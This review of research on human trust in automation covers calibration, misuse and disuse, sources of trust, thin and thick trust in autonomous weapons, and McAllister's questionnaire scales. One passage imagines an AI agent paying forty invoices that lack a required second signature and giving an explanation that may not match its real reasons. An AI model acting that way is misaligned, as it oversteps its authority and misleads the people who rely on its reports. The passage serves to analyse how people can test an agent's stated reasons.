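# Human trust in autonomous systems: what it rests on, how it changes with use, and what happens when it is misplaced

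## What it means to trust a machine

Researchers who study human trust in autonomous systems examine how people decide to rely on machines that do part of their work. The research belongs mainly to human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. It began with aircraft cockpits and process plants, where a small crew supervises controllers that run most of the time without help. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might govern relations between operators and automation much as it governs relations between people. Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, robots and software agents. In all of these settings, operators have to choose how closely to watch a system they rarely understand fully.

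Suppose an operator supervises a drone that inspects a road bridge. The drone plans its own path around the piers, photographs the concrete and marks whatever its software classes as a crack. The operator has a live picture on a tablet and a button that gives her manual control. She also has an hour of paperwork, which she can do only if she stops watching the flight.

In everyday speech, "trust" can refer to several parts of this situation. The operator's attitude includes her expectation that the drone will find the cracks and keep clear of the piers, and how easy she feels about it. She may also form an intention, meaning that she is ready to leave the drone unwatched and bear the consequences if it fails. If she then turns to her paperwork, she relies on the drone. Reliance means letting a system act, or following its advice, without checking or taking over. Trustworthiness consists of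 the properties of the drone that would justify trusting it, such as how many cracks it finds and how well it avoids obstacles. The drone has these properties whether or not anyone trusts it.

### Attitude, willingness and act

Two definitions dominate the research. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent may be a person or a machine. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about managers and employees in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

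Lee and See acknowledged that the second definition was more widely used, but they departed from it because of a model by the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In that model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The operator believes that the drone found nearly every crack last week, so she comes to regard it favourably, intends to leave it alone, and does so. Her workload, her grasp of the situation and her confidence in her own flying also affect her intention and behaviour. A researcher who defines trust as the intention or the behaviour will therefore mistake the effects of a heavy workload for the effects of trust.

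Mayer and colleagues distinguished being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. A supervisor who is willing to hand an important account to an employee risks nothing until the employee takes it over. In their model, the supervisor goes ahead if trust exceeds the risk that he or she perceives in the situation. Mayer and colleagues also restricted trust to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A drone does not clearly fit with either the employee or the weather, which is one reason why researchers on automation have often preferred Lee and See's definition.

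Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, tried to join the two definitions. They treat Lee and See's attitude as perceived trustworthiness, which a person weighs against perceived risk to arrive at Mayer's willingness. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. The model is useful, but it simplifies the older paper somewhat. Mayer and colleagues placed the weighing of risk after willingness, just before the act, and in one passage they called willingness an attitude.

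The operator's trust in the drone may not match how much she relies on it. If she doubts the crack detector but her employer has her supervise three drones at once, she cannot watch them all, so she relies on each for long stretches without trusting any. She may also trust a drone but not rely on it, because a site rule requires her to watch it while traffic passes below. Lee and See note that operators can also fail to rely on automation because they have no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

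What a study measures depends on how it defines trust. A questionnaire about how far people trust a system measures their attitude, while a log of how often they look at the screen measures their behavior. The log is evidence of their willingness to look away only if the researcher has held workload and similar pressures constant. Suppose an experiment moves a drone from an empty field to a busy road and changes nothing else. The operator's opinion of the drone may stay the same while her willingness to look away drops sharply. A researcher who defines trust as an attitude would report that risk left it unchanged, and one who defines it as willingness would report that risk greatly reduced it, though both could be right about their data.

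Questionnaires do not always distinguish trust as an attitude from trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, quotes one scale's developers as defining trust as "the attitude of a user to be willing to be vulnerable", which combines the two (*Trust in Automation (TiA)*, 2025). The entry also marks the scale down because its final items do not capture trust as the developers defined it. The developers of another scale in the database gave no definition (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). A shared "trust" label therefore does not make scores from different questionnaires interchangeable.

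### Automation and autonomy

Lee and See describe automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions within a task, including in situations its designers did not script. Automation and autonomy differ in degree. A drone that holds its altitude in a gust is automated. A drone that flies a list of waypoints the operator typed in is more automated, but it still does only what she specified. A drone that plans its own path, or turns back for a second look at a suspicious joint, has some autonomy. The same drone may do all of these in one flight.

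Car makers use a graded scale of this kind, on which level 3 means conditional automation and level 4 high automation. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, a study of trust in highly automated driving, explain that such a car drives itself only in conditions it can handle, such as on a motorway, and asks the driver to take over as it nears the edge of those conditions, which they call a system limitation. A malfunction is a sudden error in conditions the car should be able to handle. Engineers can list limitations in advance for a system that meets a narrow range of situations. The list gets harder to write as the range widens, and the operator of a very autonomous machine may discover a limit only when the machine reaches it.

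Trust matters most when a machine acts autonomously. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely and when the situation calls for behaviour that no procedure covers. But most of their evidence came from scripted automation, and in 2004 they wrote that automation shows no "truly autonomous behavior". How far the older findings apply to machines that do act autonomously is an empirical question.

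### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. A person overtrusts a system when trust exceeds its capability and undertrusts it when trust falls short. Lee and See add the concept of resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. A person whose trust barely moves while the system goes from excellent to poor has low resolution.

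An invented example shows how calibration and resolution can come apart. The drone finds 95 of every 100 cracks in daylight and 60 at dusk. Three operators each estimate how many it finds:

| | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found per 100 | 95 | 60 |
| First operator's estimate | 94 | 62 |
| Second operator's estimate | 78 | 77 |
| Third operator's estimate | 75 | 40 |

The first operator is well calibrated in both conditions. The second operator's estimates are correct on average, at 77.5, but she undertrusts the drone by day and overtrusts it at dusk because her estimate changes by only one point when its capability falls by 35. The third operator has perfect resolution, since his estimate falls by the full 35 points, but he undertrusts the drone in both conditions. Training that only raised everyone's trust would help him but would increase the second operator's overtrust at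 dusk.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Functional specificity is high when the operator trusts the drone's obstacle avoidance but doubts its crack detector, and low when she has one opinion of the whole aircraft. Temporal specificity is high when her trust follows the drone's capability from moment to moment, for example dropping as the sun goes behind the bridge. It is low when her trust follows only long-term changes, such as a lens getting dirtier over a season. Lee and See expect good calibration, high resolution and high specificity together to reduce inappropriate reliance, because the operator then trusts the right function at the right time.

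Trust is harder to measure in practice than in the table. Researchers usually measure an operator's attitude with a rating scale, and there is no natural way to convert a 5 out of 7 into a number of cracks found. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed studies that tried to improve calibration and concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can say about whether an intervention worked.

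Wisniewski and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Calibration compares trust with the system alone, but deciding whether to rely on the system requires comparing it with the alternative. In the bridge example, the operator knows that the drone finds 60 of every 100 cracks at dusk, so her view of it is accurate. She would find 80 herself but lacks confidence and thinks she would find only 40, so she wrongly hands over the inspection. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore judge the decision instead of the attitude, asking whether the person relied on the system when that was the better option. Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good reliance, but calibration is still useful because an operator who misjudges the drone will often choose badly too.

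### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and undertrust are errors of attitude. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the matching errors of behaviour when they divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching the automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. The most studied form of misuse is complacency, which is too little monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how the change affects the people who must work with it, leaving operators with whatever tasks were not automated.

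Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the event is that an alarm should detect. Suppose one in 1,000 of the drone's photographs shows a real crack, and the software flags 99 per cent of the photographs with cracks and 5 per cent of those without. In 10,000 photographs, it will flag practically all of the 10 with cracks and about 500 of the 9,990 without, so roughly one flag in fifty is genuine. An operator could reasonably learn from this to ignore the flags, but she would then miss the real cracks.

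Overtrust is distinct from misuse, and undertrust from disuse. Lee and See say only that the attitude may lead to the behaviour. The operator with three drones misuses them if she leaves a poor detector unchecked, even though she does not overtrust it, and the remedy for her is more staff. Lee and See call trust that falls short of capability "distrust", which makes distrust an error by definition. Wisniewski and colleagues, however, speak of appropriate distrust, the correct refusal to use a system that would do worse than the alternative. "Undertrust" avoids this conflict because it refers only to the error.

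### Where trust comes from

Two operators assigned the same drone on the same bridge may trust it differently before either has flown it. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 experiments in which people worked with an automated system towards some goal. They sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned.

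Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, regardless of the system. It is moderately stable, at least for trust in other people. Lee and See report that scores on the psychologist Julian Rotter's questionnaire had a correlation of 0.56 with scores from a second test seven months later. People who tend to trust automation can also be better at detecting its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about this tendency detected 53.4 per cent of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

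Situational trust depends on the setting and the operator's state. An operator may trust the same drone less over traffic than over a field, or more when she is tired and busy.

Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it by when a person gains that knowledge. In Kraus and colleagues' description, a person forms initial learned trust from information available before use. The drone's brochure and a colleague's stories would both count. Dynamic learned trust develops from experience during use. Hearsay can affect behaviour as well as opinion. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings once false alarms occur, and that gossip understating the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing.

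The division by time matters when interpreting experiments. A person who rates a drone before its first flight gives an initial trustworthiness judgement, which draws on disposition, situation and hearsay but no track record. A rating after fifty flights draws heavily on what the drone did. Lee and See expect disposition to matter most while a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship develops. A twenty-minute experiment may therefore reveal a good deal about first impressions but little about the trust of an operator who has flown the same drone for a year.

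The layers are a way of sorting findings, and Kraus and colleagues noted in 2019 that the theory had not yet been empirically validated. The review also included studies that measured a trust-related behaviour instead of trust itself, so some of the variation it sorted may be in reliance rather than trust.

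## Theories of how trust in a machine differs from trust in a person

Hoff and Bashir's layers classify trust by its source, not by what a person who trusts a machine believes about it. Theories about those beliefs began with trust between people. Psychologists and management researchers worked out what leads one person to trust another, and human-factors researchers then adapted their answers to automation. The idea of competence was easy to apply to machines, but goodwill was harder, and much of the disagreement since has been about what should replace it.

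### From a colleague's motives to a machine's purpose

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman held that people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is goodwill toward the truster, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. An airline captain might think her first officer is a gifted pilot who wishes her well, and still watch him closely because he skips checklist items when he thinks nobody will notice. Prahl (2018) points out in *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation on advice from people and from automation, that people may not trust even a very able adviser who means them harm. Of the three qualities, benevolence is closest to what McAllister called affect-based trust and is the hardest to find in a machine.

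Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) focused on how trust develops in close relationships. In Lee and See's summary, trust early in a relationship rests on predictability, or how well one partner can anticipate what the other will do. It later rests on dependability, a judgement of the partner's character based on consistent behaviour. In a mature relationship it rests on faith, a general judgement that the partner can be relied on.

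Muir argued in 1987, and again in 1994, that trust in automation develops in stages similar to those of trust between people. A captain with a new autopilot would first learn that it holds the altitude she selects. After some months in varied weather, she would consider it dependable. Eventually she would believe that it would also work in conditions she had never seen it handle. But faith in a partner rests on the belief that the partner cares and so will try to do right in new situations. An autopilot cannot care, so the captain needs some other basis for her faith in it.

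Lee and See kept the three-part structure and based trust in automation on performance, process and purpose, terms that Lee and Moray had introduced in 1992. Performance is what the automation does now and has done before, including how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The table shows how these terms correspond to the older ones, with invented questions that a captain might ask about a first officer and an autopilot.

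| Mayer and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues | Lee and See | Question about the first officer | Question about the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Predictability | Performance | Does he fly accurate approaches? | How closely does it hold the selected altitude? |
| Integrity | Dependability | Process | Does he follow procedures when nobody checks? | How does it correct for gusts, and when does it disconnect? |
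| Benevolence | Faith | Purpose | Does he want this flight to go well for all of us? | Did its designers mean it for this kind of weather? |

Suppose the autopilot has held its altitude closely for a year, including in light turbulence, which is evidence about its performance. The captain infers that the autopilot senses each gust and corrects for it, a conclusion about process. She then infers that its designers meant it for rough air, a conclusion about purpose. That conclusion may be wrong, since they may have designed it to disconnect in severe turbulence. If she had read in the manual what the autopilot was designed for, she could have reasoned from its purpose to how it would perform in weather she had not yet met.

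Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences contradict one another or what the operator sees. They also expect trust with a single basis to be fragile. For example, a captain who knows only the autopilot's record for the year has little else to support that trust when it first disconnects. Knowing that turbulence caused the disconnection would let the captain go on trusting the autopilot in calmer air.

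The old terms match the new ones only loosely. Lee and See list predictability as a part of performance, but put it under process when sorting the findings of a 1967 study. The difference between benevolence and purpose matters more. Benevolence is an attitude towards the truster, whereas purpose mostly concerns intended use. The captain may use the autopilot exactly as its designers intended even if they cared more about fuel costs than about her. If she knows the autopilot's purpose, she can tell whether it was built for her task. She rarely needs to ask this about a benevolent colleague, because he can adapt to what she is trying to do.

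Muir's stages have less support than the three bases. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that faith mattered first, then dependability, then predictability, the reverse of what Muir had predicted. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See attribute the reversal to the order in which people receive information. A captain usually gets to know a first officer by flying with him, but she reads the autopilot's manual before she has any record of its performance. They add that trust between people doesn't always follow the usual order either, as in temporary teams whose members have to trust one another at once. On this view, performance, process and purpose are levels at which a person can explain a machine's behaviour, and trust can start at any of them. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) likewise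 treats Muir and Moray's model as cross-sectional, a description of what trust consists of at one time, and relies on Hoff and Bashir to explain how trust changes.

### What a machine lacks

In *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, an integrative review, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) compared the two kinds of trust directly. Lee and See (2004) had already described several differences, beginning with intention. Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, and all concern what the other party intends. Automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, likewise note that a robot's intent is difficult to separate from that of its designers. If an autopilot saves fuel but makes the ride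 bumpier, the captain learns something about the priorities of its manufacturer or her airline.

Trust between people is also an exchange. The first officer knows that the captain is judging him, and he has a career and a working relationship to protect, so he may fly more carefully to keep her trust. An autopilot has no stake in the relationship and flies the same whether or not she trusts it. Lee and See describe this as a lack of symmetry and link it to responsibility, because operators may feel that they share responsibility with a human partner but carry all of it with a machine. Designers might restore a little of the symmetry. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) suggests that an automated system may need a model of its operator, just as the operator needs one of the system. Such a model could help an autopilot warn a distracted captain sooner, but the autopilot would still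 have no stake in keeping her trust.

People also seem to hold machines to a different standard. Alarcon and colleagues describe a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that automation will be nearly error-free, which raises trust at first but makes people less forgiving after an error. In a study cited in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a pilot thought that pilots would probably turn an automated system off after one mistake, and so lose its benefits. Hidalgo (2021), in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, reports that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that is right, people would excuse an honest mistake by a first officer more readily than the same mistake by an autopilot.

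Some machine errors are hard for a person to imagine. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks gives the example of a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which the perception software in many autonomous vehicles would read as a speed limit sign. A human driver would hardly notice the tape. A captain who has been tired herself can guess what mistakes a tired first officer will make, but her experience is a much poorer guide to the mistakes of image-recognition software.

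### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Some philosophers go further and conclude from these differences that nobody can trust a machine at all. Their argument starts from Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. We may feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, but only disappointed when something we merely rely on does. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill.

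A captain relies on her autopilot much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If trust requires that betrayal be possible, and only a party with some goodwill or commitment towards us can betray us, then she can rely on the autopilot but cannot trust it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) also reports the view that technology is reliable rather than trustworthy.

Ryan has defended this position for AI, in an argument that *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises. He distinguishes rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting what they will do from what they have done. By that standard, women could trust a sexist boss, because his record makes his behaviour predictable. The affective account therefore adds that the trustee must act out of goodwill towards the truster, and the normative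 account also considers the trustee's motives. An AI system might meet the rational standard, but Ryan argues that it cannot meet the other two, because programming a motive into a machine does not give it the capacity to feel anything.

The simplest reply is to define trust so that it doesn't require goodwill, as Lee and See do. RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly says that people can trust AI when they have certain expectations of its behaviour, without supposing that it has intentions or morals. A follower of Baier could answer that this only renames reliance.

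The two sides mean different things by "reliance", however. For Baier, it includes the expectation that something will work. Human-factors researchers use the word only for the act, so they need another word for the expectation, whether or not "trust" is the right one. The objection therefore weakens the case for applying findings about benevolence between people to machines more than it weakens studies of how people come to expect a machine to work, which it affects only a little.

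Others reply by pointing to how people behave. Prahl reviews research in which people felt guilty or betrayed when dealing with machines. The research also found that people who worked with bomb-disposal robots put themselves in danger to protect them and held funerals for those beyond repair. One school of research, known as "computers are social actors", holds that people apply social rules to machines, often without noticing. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a review of trust in people, automation and AI, cites a study in which people applied gender stereotypes to a computer simply because it had a male or female voice. Alarcon and colleagues contrast this school with the "unique-agent hypothesis", which holds that people judge machines by separate standards and react more strongly to their errors than to those of people. When Alarcon and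 colleagues compared human and robot partners, they found that breaches of trust had much the same effects with both.

This evidence shows that people can feel betrayed by a machine, not that the machine betrayed them, so Ryan could accept all of it. Part of the confusion comes from the word "affective", which Ryan uses for the goodwill of the trusted party and Lee and See use for the feelings of the person who trusts. In their account, those feelings influence her judgement more strongly than her reasoning influences her feelings. They quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, the colour of its fire and its smell, and who felt uneasy when a computer system separated him from these cues. His feelings did not depend on the boiler caring about him.

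Social responses to machines are a reason to study trust in them, but they can also lead people to misplace that trust. Lee and See describe an "analogical" route to trust, in which a person puts the other party into a familiar category and expects it to behave like others in that category. Because of a machine's polite wording, people may put it in the wrong category and expect abilities it does not have.

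*Who to Trust, How and Why* describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. A supplier can make promises and break them, so it can betray people in a way the technology cannot. If an aircraft manufacturer hides a fault in its autopilot, the captain has good reason to feel betrayed by the company. Trust in people often depends on institutions too. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession.

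Ryan agrees that people can trust a corporation, but he denies that an AI system becomes trustworthy by being part of one. He seems to be right to separate the two, on practical as well as philosophical grounds. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how fair and supportive it seemed. By analogy, a captain could trust a manufacturer to be honest and still doubt its new autopilot, perhaps because the manufacturer has disclosed the autopilot's faults. RUSI argues that trust in AI within armed forces also depends on command structures, culture and leadership, and cannot come from better data and clearer explanations alone.

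### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Roff and Danks (2018) accept that people can trust a machine in one sense and ask whether that sense is enough. They distinguish two kinds of trust. The first depends only on judging that something is predictable and reliable, and can apply to any artefact. The second depends on understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions. In the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. A person with thin trust knows what the trustee will do in familiar situations, while a person with thick trust knows why it acts and so has some idea of what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

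Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, meaning that they can predict what it will do. A rifle has no reasons for firing, so there is nothing to understand beyond its mechanism. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, which requires understanding each other's reasons, because battle keeps producing situations that no training covered. Roff and Danks consider weapons that would select and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in context and make plans that reach beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon would behave in new ways even in familiar settings, so soldiers could not predict it well enough for thin trust. They could not have thick trust in it either, because they would not know its reasons, and human ideas of belief and desire might not apply to it. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of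 the near future.

Autonomy in planning and autonomy in learning make a system harder to predict in different ways. A system that plans may pursue the same goal by a different route each time. In Increment, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in does not know how it will move or whom it will treat as hostile. With a system that learns, the track record may also belong to an earlier version. Suppose an airline captain has used the same autopilot for a year, and her airline replaces it with one that plans its own way around storms and changes its methods after every flight. Her experience with the old autopilot is little help in predicting the new one, and even after fifty flights with the new one, she would be relying on what she saw of methods it may have since dropped.

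Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, turned the distinction into a formula. One agent's trust in another is a weighted sum of two terms:

trust = α × (trust from past reliability) + β × (trust from knowledge of the other agent)

With no shared history, the first term is zero, and only knowledge of the other agent remains. The paper concentrates on knowledge of values, which it scores as the number of values the two agents share minus the number of the truster's values that conflict with the other's. Suppose the captain values safety, comfort and punctuality, and the new autopilot is set to prioritise safety, comfort and saving fuel. If saving fuel means flying slower, it conflicts with punctuality, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

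The formula shows that a list of an agent's values does little to settle whether to trust it. Every value counts equally, so an autopilot that shared her concern for comfort and punctuality but had a setting opposed to safety would also score 1. Chhogyal and colleagues interpret trust in the weighted sum as a probability, but the score is a whole number that can be negative, so it would also need rescaling. They also assume that programmers have explicitly written each agent's values into it, whereas Roff and Danks are worried about systems whose values nobody can list.

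The paradox may be too strong in one respect, because a planning system can have predictable limits even when its route is unpredictable. If engineers can show that the new autopilot will never descend below a safe altitude, the captain can have thin trust in that limit without knowing which way it will turn. This helps only with limits that someone thought to set, and only while the system correctly identifies its situation. Danks doubts the second condition, saying in Increment that developers are good at making systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but not necessarily at making them recognise when the context has changed. Trust in a less autonomous system is not necessarily safe either. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

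Roff and Danks propose several ways for soldiers to gain the trust they lack in autonomous weapons. A specialist could handle the weapon, as handlers work with military dogs. The whole unit could train with it, starting with low-stakes missions. Developers and procurement officials could change their methods so that everyone involved understands the system and its uses. The comparison with dogs fits the theory poorly, because a handler does not know a dog's reasons as he knows a fellow soldier's. He learns what the dog will do by spending a long time with it in many situations. If that produces thick trust, then thick trust can grow out of watching behaviour, and the two kinds of trust are less distinct than they first appear.

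### Agents that give reasons

The argument was about weapons that could not explain themselves, whereas current AI agents can at least appear to. Such an agent is typically software built on a language model. It takes a request in ordinary language, works out what the person wants and carries out the steps, often with a written explanation of its reasons. For example, an office manager might ask an agent to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday. The agent might find forty that lack the required second signature, pay them anyway, and write that late payment would have hurt the suppliers.

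The part of the argument about prediction still applies. The agent's record may not have shown the manager what it would do with unsigned invoices, and she could not be sure what goal it would infer from her request, since "clear" could mean pay or sort. Lee and See's idea of purpose helps her less than it helps the captain, because an autopilot's designers can state the conditions they built it for, while the designers of a general-purpose agent never considered these invoices. The agent inferred its goal from her sentence.

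The part about reasons is harder to judge. If concern for the suppliers really did lead to the payments, the manager has learned something about the agent's priorities, which Danks says a person must know to trust a system in new circumstances. But the explanation is also the agent's output, and it may not describe what led to the payments. The agent might have paid every invoice because it treated an empty list as the goal.

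She can check by giving it a test batch of unsigned invoices that nobody is waiting for. If it pays those as well, the explanation was wrong or at best incomplete. If it holds them back, the explanation has passed one test, and she can try others. A stated reason gives her a prediction to test, which the soldiers in Roff and Danks's argument did not have. It supports thick trust only to the extent that such predictions come true, so she needs a track record of the agent's explanations as well as its actions.

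In practice the manager may not wait for one. Lee and See noted in 2004 that people may attribute motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech, and an agent that writes fluent explanations has more of these characteristics than the systems they reviewed. A colleague who gave the same explanation would also have to answer for the forty payments. Because the agent cannot, as Li and colleagues say of AI in general, the manager has to answer for them herself or take the matter up with the supplier.

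## Questionnaire studies of cognition-based and affect-based trust

Questionnaire researchers study what a person's trust is based on. This is a narrower question than whether a machine can deserve the kind of trust that depends on goodwill, which philosophers dispute. An office manager might trust one colleague with her figures because he never makes mistakes (cognition-based trust), and another with her worries because they are fond of each other (affect-based trust). If her answers to a questionnaire can separate these two kinds of trust in people, they might also show which kind she has in a machine. Most of this research uses a scale written in the 1990s for coworkers, and the scale's weaknesses remained when researchers applied it to cars and robots.

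### McAllister's managers

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, defined trust between people as the extent to which one person is confident in another's words, actions and decisions, and willing to act on them. He distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, from affect-based trust, which rests on the care and concern that each person feels for the other.

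McAllister recruited through an executive MBA programme in southern California. Eighty students and alumni each brought in two colleagues from other departments, one they worked with well and one they worked with less well, so that the sample would include both strong and weak relationships. The study included 194 managers and professionals, and their answers produced 175 pairs in which one person rated the other. Nearly three-quarters were highly educated men, and he warned against generalising far beyond such people.

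To build the scale, he drafted 48 statements and had eleven scholars sort them by the form of trust they expressed. He kept eleven statements after a trial with business students. Six concern cognition-based trust, for example that the colleague's track record gives no reason to doubt his competence. Five concern affect-based trust, for example that both people would feel a loss if one of them moved to another post. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

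McAllister then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer alike and treats each group as the sign of one underlying attitude. The statements fell into the two groups he expected, and a model that treated the two attitudes as one fitted the answers significantly worse. Cognition-based trust was higher on average (5.43 against 4.71), and the two correlated at 0.63. Managers who thought a colleague dependable usually felt close to that colleague too, but many did not.

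Managers had more affect-based trust in colleagues who dealt with them often, and in those who reported taking time to listen to the managers' problems. Practical help, such as taking over some of a manager's work, made no detectable difference. Cognition-based trust was by far the best predictor of affect-based trust.

McAllister had much less success in explaining cognition-based trust. He expected it to depend on how reliably the colleague did the job, on the colleague's professional credentials and on a shared ethnic background, but found support for none of these. The result for reliability is odd, since this form of trust is supposed to rest on it. His measure may partly explain the result, because colleagues rated their own reliability and nearly all of them rated it highly (the average was 6.22 out of 7), which left little variation to compare with differences in trust. When a superior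 rated the colleague's performance instead, the ratings correlated at 0.40 with the manager's cognition-based trust. McAllister suspected that managers had relied on the colleague's reputation.

He also argued that affect-based trust develops from cognition-based trust. If a colleague who has not yet proved dependable offers to stay late and help, the manager may think he is trying to impress her. Once he has a good record, she is more likely to see the same offer as kindness. Affect-based trust may later persist even when the cognition-based trust beneath it would have weakened, because a manager who is convinced that her colleague cares about her will explain away his lapses.

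McAllister's data fit the first half of this claim but cannot establish it. Everyone answered at one time, and he assumed that cognition-based trust came first and could not test the reverse. He did not test the second half, which came from earlier psychological work on close relationships and on how feelings persist after the reasons for them have gone. If the second half held for machines, an operator who had grown fond of a system might go on relying on it after its performance declined.

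### Feelings, or beliefs about a relationship

In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, a review of research on the two forms, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) argue that McAllister's affect scale mostly does not measure affect, the term psychologists use for emotions and moods. Most of the statements in the scale describe what the respondent believes about a relationship, and a manager can believe that a colleague would listen to her troubles without feeling any emotion. On this view, both of McAllister's scales measure beliefs, one set about the colleague as a person and the other about the relationship.

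To check this, Legood and colleagues asked 31 experts with doctorates in organisational behaviour or psychology to classify 64 statements from five trust scales as cognitive, affective or other. The table shows how many experts chose each label for the five statements in McAllister's affect scale, which are shortened here.

| Statement | Affective | Cognitive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would feel a loss if one were transferred | 25 | 4 | 2 |
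| The two freely share ideas, feelings and hopes | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Both have invested emotionally in the working relationship | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| The colleague would respond caringly to a problem | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| The respondent can talk freely about difficulties at work | 3 | 7 | 21 |

Only 43 per cent of these ratings were "affective". The cognition scale did better, with 74 per cent of ratings "cognitive".

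The 43 per cent is a rough figure, because the experts seem to have responded to wording as well as content. In another of the five scales, 27 of them labelled a statement "cognitive" when it began "I think" and said that a person tells the truth in negotiations. Only 12 chose that label for a nearly equivalent statement that began "I feel" and said that the person negotiates honestly. Still, most of McAllister's affect statements contain neither "think" nor "feel", and the experts could not agree on those either.

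Legood and colleagues then reviewed 184 studies of the two forms of trust, 86 per cent of which used McAllister's scale, sometimes adapted or combined with other items. They cite an earlier meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) of teams that found a correlation of 0.76 between the two forms. Their own meta-analysis covered the 106 studies that measured both forms and met their other criteria. It found correlations of 0.77 for trust in leaders and 0.69 for trust in co-workers. These figures are corrected for random error in people's answers, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Without the correction, the figure for co-workers was 0.59, so McAllister's original 0.63 was typical.

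A correlation of 0.76 between cognition-based and affect-based trust means that the two measures share 58 per cent of their variation (0.76 squared). Suppose 100 employees are all in the upper half of their organisation for cognition-based trust in their team. If the two forms were unrelated, about 50 of them would also be in the upper half for affect-based trust. With a correlation of 0.76 and scores that follow a bell curve, about 77 would be. Researchers need people like the other 23, who are in the upper half for one form and the lower half for the other, to tell whether the two forms have different effects, and a study of ordinary size contains few of them.

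With so much overlap, a study needs about 2.4 times as many participants to estimate the separate effect of each form as precisely as it could if the two were unrelated. In smaller studies, chance will tend to determine which form appears to have the effect. This may be one reason why, as Legood and colleagues found, some studies link only affect-based trust to job performance and others only cognition-based trust. When they pooled the results, the two forms had almost the same correlation with performance in the job itself, 0.25 for affect-based trust in a leader and 0.22 for cognition-based trust. Their correlations with the fairness of an organisation's procedures were 0.69 and 0.70, respectively.

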